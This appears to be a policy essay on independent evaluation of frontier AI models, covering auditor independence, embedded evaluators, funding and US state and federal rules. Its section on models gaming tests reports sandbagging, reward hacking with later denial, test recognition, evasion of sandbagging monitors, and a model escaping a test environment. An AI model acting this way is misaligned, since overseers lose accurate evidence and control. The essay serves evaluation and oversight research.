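Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not.

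Factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. This matters for AI because honest testing is meant to change what developers do.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. So the false reports did not come from a lack of skill or equipment.

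The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the central fee or the repeat checks. Pollution is also much easier to check than an AI model's abilities, because technicians using the same instrument should get similar readings from the same chimney, whereas AI evaluators can honestly reach different results and have no true value to compare them with.

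A certifier could still copy much of it. The certifier could draw an evaluator at random from a qualified list, pay a fixed fee, and have someone else rerun a sample of the tests on the same version of the model under the same protocol. The rerun would reveal careless or invented results, but it would not reveal a mistake in the tasks.

### The standards that evaluators have set for themselves

Nothing like the Gujarat system exists for frontier AI. Eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and the Forum has published a minimum standard, AEF-1. According to Adan and colleagues' summary of the standard, evaluators need at least the freedom to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope,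 the methods and the presentation of the results.

These conditions cover how evaluators work once chosen. A developer can meet all of them and still choose the most lenient evaluator available.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had just promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access when the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on September 18, 2026. Its more than 100 signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions for providing this access credibly. Developers should use independent evaluators, hire several with different views and expertise, and give them the access of highly privileged employees. They should let evaluators publish their findings and evidence, subject only to a time-limited redaction process that protects critical interests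 such as security and privacy. They should not retaliate over unflattering findings by suing evaluators or cutting off their funding.

To be independent, an embedded evaluator should share no ownership with the developer, have no other significant commercial business with it, and receive no payment that depends on the findings. The evaluator should also disclose possible conflicts of interest. Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from doing so over FrontierMath.

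Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on the same day, but this choice does not meet that condition. The evaluator is Accenture, a large consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is also one of Anthropic's major customers. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group built around Anthropic's Claude models, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). A damaging finding about Claude would therefore hurt a product that Accenture's consultants recommend to clients.

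Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve its evaluations. That may be true, but Accenture gets this knowledge from the same business that creates its conflict of interest. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company says that the money should come from a pooled or government source, and that it is paying Accenture directly because neither exists.

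Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess, similar to how American law has restricted financial auditors since 2002. They would exclude from an assessment anyone who owns shares in the company or has a close relative who does.

### The case for working inside the developer

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an API. When *Frontier AI Auditing* appeared in January 2026, they rarely had more than a few weeks to do so, and sometimes only days. Developers seldom showed them training data or a model's written reasoning, and often would not promise to keep the evaluators' tasks out of training. Some developers updated the model during a test, or substituted a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy.

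Embedded assessment gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, usually in the developer's own offices. This could close several gaps that hidden tasks and fixed protocols leave. The evaluators could look up how many versions the developer had tried, search the training data for their own tasks, and check that the released version was the one tested. An evaluator with only API access has to take the developer's word for all of this.

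*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for placing evaluators inside AI companies mostly on other grounds. Developers now use AI agents widely in their own research, and outsiders cannot see how well a company monitors those agents. Sensitive records can also be safer if evaluators read them on site than if the company sends them out. Evaluators who find something odd can also ask nearby staff about it.

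In a small early trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. METR lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October, in which a METR employee and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research also found new weaknesses.

The two organisations had already spent six days at OpenAI that summer, after its models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even on site, the evaluators did not have enough time or access. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

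Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A developer that refuses a request for information should have to explain why. If evaluators raise a serious concern and the company does not deal with it, the concern should go to the board and, in the worst cases, eventually to a government body.

### Does access make evaluators dependent?

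The deeper an evaluator's access, the more it loses if the developer takes that access away. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside some banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority, and a bank cannot remove them for writing a critical report. Gyges is right that revocable authority is a weakness, and this applies to Accenture and to evaluators at OpenAI as much as to METR.

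Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding evaluators will make evaluation on the developer's terms seem normal. Some protections developers want would add to this problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could supervise evaluators on its premises to protect its secrets, but this would also let the company learn what the evaluators suspect.

Embedding evaluators in a company can also make them more alike. If three teams work in the same office, rely on the same internal dashboards and hear the same explanations from the same staff, they may all share the same misunderstanding. A certifier would do well to keep at least one evaluator outside, with sealed tasks and no briefing from the company. The signatories of the Forum's letter also think embedding should add to outside scrutiny rather than replace it.

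### Who decides what the public may read?

Embedded evaluators see trade secrets, so the developer will want some say over their reports. Under METR's published terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered February and March 2026, any company could withdraw partway through and could redact non-public information about itself. METR disclosed in the report that it mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and that some supporting details were removed without a note.

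A later review gave the developer even more formal power. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole document. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced new terms for evaluators on October 15.

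Under the new terms, six METR employees work at Anthropic with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. However, it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's next large report, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, showed how much that power matters. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised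 by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Different ways of analysing the main benchmark gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

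*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why evaluators' conclusions are not enough without the evidence behind them. A financial auditor checks accounts against rules that the whole profession knows, but there are no settled methods for judging whether a company might lose control of its AI. An evaluator's conclusion therefore rests on personal judgement that readers cannot inspect. Keeping the evidence secret also makes it harder for others to develop better methods.

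Anthropic's reasons for secrecy are sound, but a company could also use them to hide evidence that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders could not tell the difference. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Publishing a way to speed up AI research could itself increase the risk that METR was assessing.

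METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has more than one plausible interpretation, so it would be useful for a second evaluator with the same access to analyze it separately and report whether it reached the same conclusion, without revealing the evidence. A certifier should also see the unredacted report before it decides. Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the evaluator, limit the developer to narrow redactions of sensitive material, and have the evaluator state whether any redactions matter to the conclusions.

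### Shared staff and a shared outlook

Gyges also objects to personal ties between evaluators and AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would have to step aside.

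Friendship could lead an evaluator to soften a finding. METR's recent record counts against the strongest version of this charge, since it attacked Anthropic's monitoring system, published a disagreement over the company's threshold, and told readers about the missing evidence. Two of those three things happened after Gyges wrote. This record is not conclusive, because METR still agreed with Anthropic on the main point, that the risk was low, though that may have been correct.

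A shared outlook is the harder problem. People who trained together, read the same papers and worry about the same dangers will tend to design similar tests, so they can be entirely frank with a developer and still miss what its own staff missed. In the formula at the start, social ties may raise $s$, the share of faults that nobody finds, even if they don't make anyone less truthful. Kalkar and colleagues see a sign of this shared outlook in plans for independent verification, which they argue concentrate on catastrophic risks at frontier companies and neglect everyday harms, such as those from AI systems that screen job applicants or tutor children. They run or work for organisations that evaluate such uses, so they have an interest in making this argument.

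A strict ban on ties to developers would disqualify many of the people who can do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier models for safety, including those in government institutes. It recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Until there are more evaluators, a certifier could accept some with close ties if they disclose those ties, and pair them with people from other backgrounds. Someone who has spent years testing medical devices or investigating fraud may know less about language models, but is unlikely to overlook the same things.

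### Ways to pay

No arrangement removes every source of pressure, but they differ in who has the power to drop an evaluator after an unwelcome report.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract, as with Accenture | The developer | The developer | The evaluator may soften findings to keep the contract |
| Donations, as with METR | Donors | The developer, by granting access | The developer can refuse access next time |
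| Review ordered by a regulator, as in British finance | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm | A firm that makes the appointment can still shop around |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer has little reason to look for harms it does not cover |
| Compulsory common fund | All developers, through fees | An independent administrator | It needs a law, and enough qualified evaluators |

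Donations have worked better as a way to fund evaluators than might be expected. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can withstand losing a developer's goodwill. But donors have their own views about which risks matter, and donations are unlikely to pay for testing every model in every field.

Kalkar and colleagues favour the common fund. The law would make developers pay fees in advance, as American drug companies have done since 1992 to fund government reviews of their drugs. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting an assessment plan. A committee on which neither developers nor bidders could vote would discard inadequate plans before comparing prices, and would spread the work among the evaluators that qualified. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a lack of expertise, but could not pick a replacement.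 The fund would pay the evaluator after each stage, whatever it found, with no bonus for finding more faults. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the first evaluator could block.

This arrangement shares most of the features that worked in Gujarat: an outsider assigns the evaluators, the money comes from a central source, and someone checks the results. The main difference is the bidding. Gujarat's fixed fee removed price competition, which seems safer while few people can tell a thorough AI evaluation from a superficial one.

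Even with a fund, a developer could guess which evaluators were coming and prepare for their methods if only two or three teams were qualified to test for, say, biological risks. Evaluators would also need a legal right of access, or developers could still punish them by withholding information. *Frontier AI Auditing* does not recommend any one way of paying evaluators because there is so little evidence about which works.

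Developers could fund evaluators through an independent trust before any law requires it. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, and no one can end a contract early without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year with Accenture, which would be ample to fund a similar trust. The trustees could choose the evaluators and protect them while the money lasted, but the company would still decide whether to refill the trust.

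## What if the model itself games the test?

Hidden tasks, fresh tasks and fixed protocols guard against gaming by people. They depend on the model trying its best at every task and behaving during a test as it would with a customer.

A model can game a test by recognising it and behaving better than it otherwise would, which mainly distorts tests of behaviour. It can also underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging, which mainly distorts tests of dangerous capability. Or it can take a shortcut, such as exploiting a bug in the scoring software, and get credit for a task it has not done. These problems need different remedies, although a model that recognises a test is better able to sandbag or take shortcuts.

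### How often do models recognise a test?

Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". One way to measure it is to show a model records of past conversations and ask which ones came from tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models, using 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. For each model, they used a fifth of the records to choose up to five questions that worked well, then scored every record by the share of answers that called it a test.

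The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means the model will rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one about 89% of the time. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored higher than the company's older ones.

Even imperfect test recognition could badly distort a result. If the scores for tests and real use follow bell curves of equal width, a model at 0.89 could identify about two-thirds of tests while mistaking only 10% of real conversations for tests. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. The evaluator would then measure a misbehavior rate of about 3%, while the rate in real use would be 9%.

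Models may be worse at recognizing tests when nobody asks them to look for them, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound. That bound holds only if the models answered honestly. The wording of the question also matters. GPT-5.4 almost never identified tasks from two work-like benchmarks as tests when asked about the motive behind the tasks, but usually did when asked where they came from. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

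The other common method is to read the reasoning that a model writes before answering and count how often it mentions a test. The table includes such results from Li and colleagues' review of earlier work, OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Share showing awareness | How it was measured |
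|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Up to a third of runs | Apollo read its reasoning in tests for scheming |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Rose from 20% to 80% during training | Anthropic tracked mentions in its reasoning |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 52% | Apollo read its reasoning in a sandbagging test |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 0.8% in writing, 6.5% unwritten | Anthropic compared its reasoning with signals inside the model |
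| GPT-6 Astra (2026), tests for deception and sabotage | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum effort | Apollo read its reasoning in six test environments |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026), replayed office work | 9.6% | OpenAI analysed its reasoning on its own staff's past programming tasks |

These figures depend too much on the test to be used to rank the models. Astra mentioned a test more than four times as often in Apollo's environments as in the replayed office work. A model can also recognise a test without writing that down, so a low figure isn't necessarily reassuring. Transformer, an AI newsletter, points out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so it may recognise tests more often than its figure suggests.

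### Does recognition change what models do?

Recognizing a test is a problem only if it changes how a model behaves. Apollo and OpenAI tested this on the model o3 by editing its written reasoning. When they removed thoughts about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a simple count. However, o3 often took covert actions even when its reasoning mentioned a test.

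Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges on a simulated network. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the network might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks such targets only when it knows that nothing is real, the test overstates the danger, but the institute did not yet know whether this was so. It also warned that models from other companies had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting outside their assigned limits.

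In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days to test Astra and found frequent evaluation awareness, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, meaning whether the model reliably acts as its developers intend. A certifier in Apollo's position should record "insufficient evidence" rather than a pass, as Kalkar and colleagues' proposal would allow.

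### Deliberately low scores

Halden's model needs expensive protections if it solves 40% of the hacking tasks. Suppose it could solve 50% but deliberately fails three in ten of those. It would score 35%, and each deliberate failure might look like a lack of ability.

To test whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, Apollo indicated to the model that a high score might lead its developer to remove the ability or block its release. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third test. But its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, and in none of the otherwise similar samples without the incentive. A model that realised someone was checking for sandbagging would have a good reason to answer correctly, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

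Apollo reports that researchers have observed strategic underperformance, or sandbagging, in some older models, including o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may be better at hiding it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without alerting monitors built to detect sandbagging. This doesn't show that Astra would sandbag without being told to, but it means an evaluator can't take an absence of alarms as proof of honest effort.

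### Credit for work the model did not do

Taking shortcuts is usually called reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code or interfered with the setup of a task. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them, so they had not simply misunderstood the task.

Shortcuts can greatly change a result. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. After human reviewers excluded successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

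In July 2026 the UK institute reported results from five frontier models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An evaluator therefore can't rely on asking the model whether it cheated. Asking for good behaviour beforehand may not work either. In one comparison in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), reward hacking occurred in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

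BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require an agent to find obscure facts online. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's March 2026 account of the test as an example of a model cheating by exploiting its knowledge that a task is an evaluation. In a version of the test with several agents working together, an improved detection system found 11 unintended solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 that the original system had missed. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions. The model got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports that 5 of 11 remained correct and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

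The corrections are small, but Anthropic found the cases only after publishing the original scores. The corrections also show why an evaluator needs a rule for scoring shortcuts. On the single-agent version, Anthropic marked the newly discovered cases wrong without a second attempt. If it had done the same on the multi-agent version, Opus would have lost about 0.87 points instead of 0.24.

The newest models from some companies appear to cheat much less than their rivals. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker on December 1, 2026 that tests agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took shortcuts 0.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Such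 a large gap is unlikely to be luck, but 25 scenarios cover only some of the shortcuts a model might find. A model could also have a low rate partly because it recognized the test.

OpenAI's own comparison of two model generations has a similar weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would stay within its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The system card notes that Astra often reasoned about whether the task was intentionally impossible. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, also doubts that OpenAI could have fixed such serious problems in the two months or less between releases. OpenAI credits changes to its training data and to how it graded the model during training. These changes could have produced a real improvement, but a single test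 that Astra may have recognised as a test can't establish how large it was.

### What the other safeguards can do

New tasks prevent a model from relying on memorised answers, but the model can still recognise that it is being tested, because a new task can look as much like a test as an old one. New tasks can also introduce new shortcuts, since nobody has had time to find the bugs in their scoring.

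Sealing a test does not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, because the model has to see the task even though the developer cannot. Sealing does help prevent the model from looking up the answers by keeping them off the web, but only if the model cannot reach them somewhere else. The Hugging Face break-in, after which OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation, shows why evaluators should isolate a test from everything the model does not need to reach. However, isolation may make the test look less like real use.

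Using several evaluators helps only if their tests differ enough that a model does not recognise them all.

A fixed protocol can also require evaluators to review transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did, and to report how many they read. If a model takes a shortcut in 2% of runs, a reviewer who reads 50 random transcripts has about a 36% chance of seeing no examples of it. With 150 transcripts, the chance is about 5%. The reviewer should check successful runs for shortcuts and failed runs for signs of sandbagging.

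The protocol should also state in advance how to score a shortcut. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may understate its ability. In the multi-agent BrowseComp tests, the two Claude models solved 13 of the 22 flagged questions once the leaks were gone. A reasonable rule is to close the shortcut, run the task again and publish the score both ways. On a hacking test, the evaluator should also report the shortcut as a separate finding, because breaking into the scoring system may itself demonstrate the dangerous ability.

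Evaluators also need a rule for runs in which a model mentions the test. OpenAI suggests treating evaluations in which a model reasons about its grading much like contaminated ones. If evaluators leave out the affected runs, the rest may not be representative, because a model might notice the test most often in scenarios likely to elicit misbehavior. It would be safer to report results with and without those runs.

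All this depends partly on models' written reasoning, which is becoming a less reliable guide. OpenAI tested whether models could obey instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. As models gain more control over their reasoning, evaluators have less reason to trust it as an unguarded record.

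### Realistic tasks and real use

One response is to make tests more like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming agent. It kept each conversation up to the last step, had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending, and used another model to simulate any tool responses. A monitor then looked for misaligned behaviour, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. It raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

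The replay was fairly convincing. When another model was asked to pick the original ending over Astra's new one, it chose wrongly 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. But Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model showed signs of awareness, so awareness that the models put in writing does not explain Astra's advantage.

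This method is hard for an outsider to copy because serious flags were so rare. An evaluator replaying 1,000 tasks would expect fewer than one serious flag for Astra and between one and two for Sol, too few to compare the models. The developer also owns the conversations, so a test built from them is not hidden from the developer. Ordinary office work contains few chances to build a weapon, so replays can reveal careless or deceptive behaviour but not most dangerous capabilities.

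A certifier could also compare test results with what the model does after release. If a model rarely breaks rules in tests but often does so with customers, the test has probably missed something. The comparison might expose sandbagging too, for example if a model failed to find software flaws in a test but found similar ones for customers. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's external use that involves tools, so some of the necessary data exists.

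But this evidence comes after release, when a dangerous model may already have done harm. Customers' requests also differ from test tasks, so a difference in rates does not prove gaming. Outsiders usually depend on the developer to supply the records and run the monitors.

### Looking inside the model

Apollo argues that evaluators need access to what happens inside a model. As a model works, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can compare activations from test-like prompts with those from realistic ones and look for a pattern that distinguishes the two. A detector for this pattern, called a probe, may show that a model has recognised a test even if its written reasoning does not mention it. A method of this kind produced the 6.5% figure for Mythos Preview, about eight times the rate in its written reasoning. Another technique, which turns activations into written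 explanations, found signs of test awareness 16% of the time in a case where the model never mentioned it.

Researchers can also suppress the pattern, a technique known as steering, and run the test again. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found that some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. This suggests the ordinary tests had made both models look somewhat better than they were.

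Apollo wants outside evaluators to receive, at a minimum, the model's full written reasoning, its activations, a version with fewer safeguards, and permission to fine-tune the model (give it a short extra round of training). Fine-tuning could help detect sandbagging, because if a little training on similar tasks suddenly produces a high score, the model may have had the ability all along. Apollo also says that if a developer's own testers can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from this access, but its argument is still strong because an outsider who has only the model's answers cannot check what the developer found by looking inside the model.

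Internal access also has limits. A probe might react to formal or artificial wording instead of the model's recognition of a test, and evaluators have no certain record of what the model recognised to check the probe against. Suppressing a pattern can disturb other behaviour, so an increase in misbehaviour after steering may not show exactly what the model would do in real use. Apollo claims that evaluators must assume test awareness always materially affects their results. This goes further than the evidence, but the assumption is a sensible precaution when a model's release depends on those results.

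Developers will also worry about their secrets. Apollo suggests isolated environments for sensitive tests but leaves the technical details for later research. Secure enclaves might eventually let an evaluator run a probe without seeing the weights, but the Gemini pilot collected only the model's answers. If the developer allows it, embedded evaluators could work with a model's internals sooner, on the developer's own machines.

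## Do present rules require these safeguards?

Present rules mostly do not require these safeguards. None of the American rules written for frontier AI requires developers to submit their models to a hidden test, and the first compulsory audits start in 2028. The federal government has ordered a classified test of hacking ability, but developers may decline it. California and Connecticut are setting up schemes to approve independent evaluators, but developers will not have to hire them. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would go much further.

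### A classified test that developers may decline

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026).

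A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer also helps choose those partners.

All of this is voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence, permit or clearance for new models. It sets no schedule for repeat tests. A worrying result leads only to the model's designation, and the order does not stop the developer from releasing the model.

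The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that dangerous models could escape review if major developers refuse to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The government gets at most 30 days, which is much longer than the three days Apollo had to test GPT-6 Astra, but it may get less.

The order set an August 1 deadline for the test and the voluntary arrangements. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticized the continued lack of public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have to build the test.

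Developers may feel less free to refuse than the order suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies that saw this happen to a competitor have a reason to volunteer. The Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' cooperation.

### What the secrecy protects

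The order does not explain why the test is classified, but some reasons are easy to guess. A realistic hacking test might contain working attacks on software that people still use. It might also reveal which flaws the NSA knows about. And published tasks could end up in the training data of the models the government wants to test.

The order is more explicit about protecting developers' secrets. It sets requirements for government access to a model, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems gives attackers another target.

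Classifying a test does not necessarily keep its tasks from the developer. The order tells agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not specify whether this could include the tasks or where the model will run. Testing through an ordinary API would expose the tasks to the developer, so the NSA would probably need its own copy of the model, as NIST has in its AITE programme, or a secure facility at the developer.

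The case for keeping the threshold secret is weaker because, as with emissions limits, outsiders need to know it to tell whether the agency applies it equally to every company. The government could describe the threshold in general terms, much as OpenAI does for its own "Critical" level, and classify only the tasks.

### One agency as rule-maker and judge

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

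The order is less clear about this than the criticism implies. Several agencies develop the test together, and the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase could refer to the threshold, to the designation of a particular model, or to both. But the criticism holds on any reading, because everyone the director must consult works for the same government.

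The NSA has no commercial interest in making a model look safe, but it may have an interest in making one look dangerous. Designating a model as covered gives the government a chance to use it early, and the NSA, which spies on foreign computer networks, could benefit from a model that is good at hacking. Nothing suggests that the NSA has acted on this interest, but outsiders could not easily find out if it had.

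The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. They already have secure facilities and government contracts, and they do not depend on AI developers for money because their outside work is restricted. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services.

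This is a practical way to catch technical errors, though it would add time and cost. It would do less to restrain an agency determined to reach a particular answer, because the centres would be independent of developers but not of the Department of Defense, which sponsors their work and includes the NSA. Having two centres write separate tasks would help more than having one centre check the NSA's.

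### Illinois will audit whether developers follow their own rules

Illinois passed the first American law requiring outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Similar laws in California and New York require developers to describe how they use outside assessors but do not require an audit.

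The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each of these companies to publish a safety framework from January 2028 and to hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's framework and reporting duties. The framework must explain how the company defines dangerous capabilities, tests for them and decides whether to release a model, but the company chooses the tests and thresholds.

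Suppose Halden commits in its framework to run one hacking test, with a budget of 10 million tokens per task, and to treat a score of 40% or higher as dangerous. The model scores 35%, and Halden releases it. The auditor can confirm that Halden did what it promised. Halden could still pass the audit even if the model would have scored 45% with 100 million tokens per task, because the law sets no minimum for elicitation.

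Publishing a threshold in advance partly commits a company to it, but Illinois law does not require the company to judge a model by the threshold in force when testing began. A company that makes an important change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify it. If Halden's model scored 42%, Halden could therefore raise its threshold to 45%, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later, though the public explanation would probably be embarrassing.

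The law is stronger against selective reporting. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If Halden ran five hacking tests and published only the most reassuring result, it might break this rule. The company must also give an auditor all the material that the audit reasonably requires, so an auditor would have a better chance of finding the other four tests than an evaluator who can only query the model.

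However, Halden could make that material awkward to use. To protect its secrets, it may restrict auditors' note-taking and copying and make them work on its premises. It may also redact the report before publishing it, and it need only send the state the redacted version.

Halden chooses and pays its auditor. Its payments cannot depend on the findings, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other. The law's list of definitions omits that term, so it is unclear whether Accenture, for example, could audit Anthropic despite their business ties. The audit clause does not stop a company from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

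A bad audit does not block a release. It can lead the state's attorney general to sue for breaches of the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the larger penalty is at most 0.6% of one year's revenue, so bad publicity may worry it more.

Illinois may also struggle to find auditors. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue that the law describes a profession that does not yet exist. Latham & Watkins also expect a shortage, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI researchers may never have done an audit. A shortage would make it harder for a company to find an auditor with no ties to it, though developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare.

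### Approved evaluators that nobody has to hire

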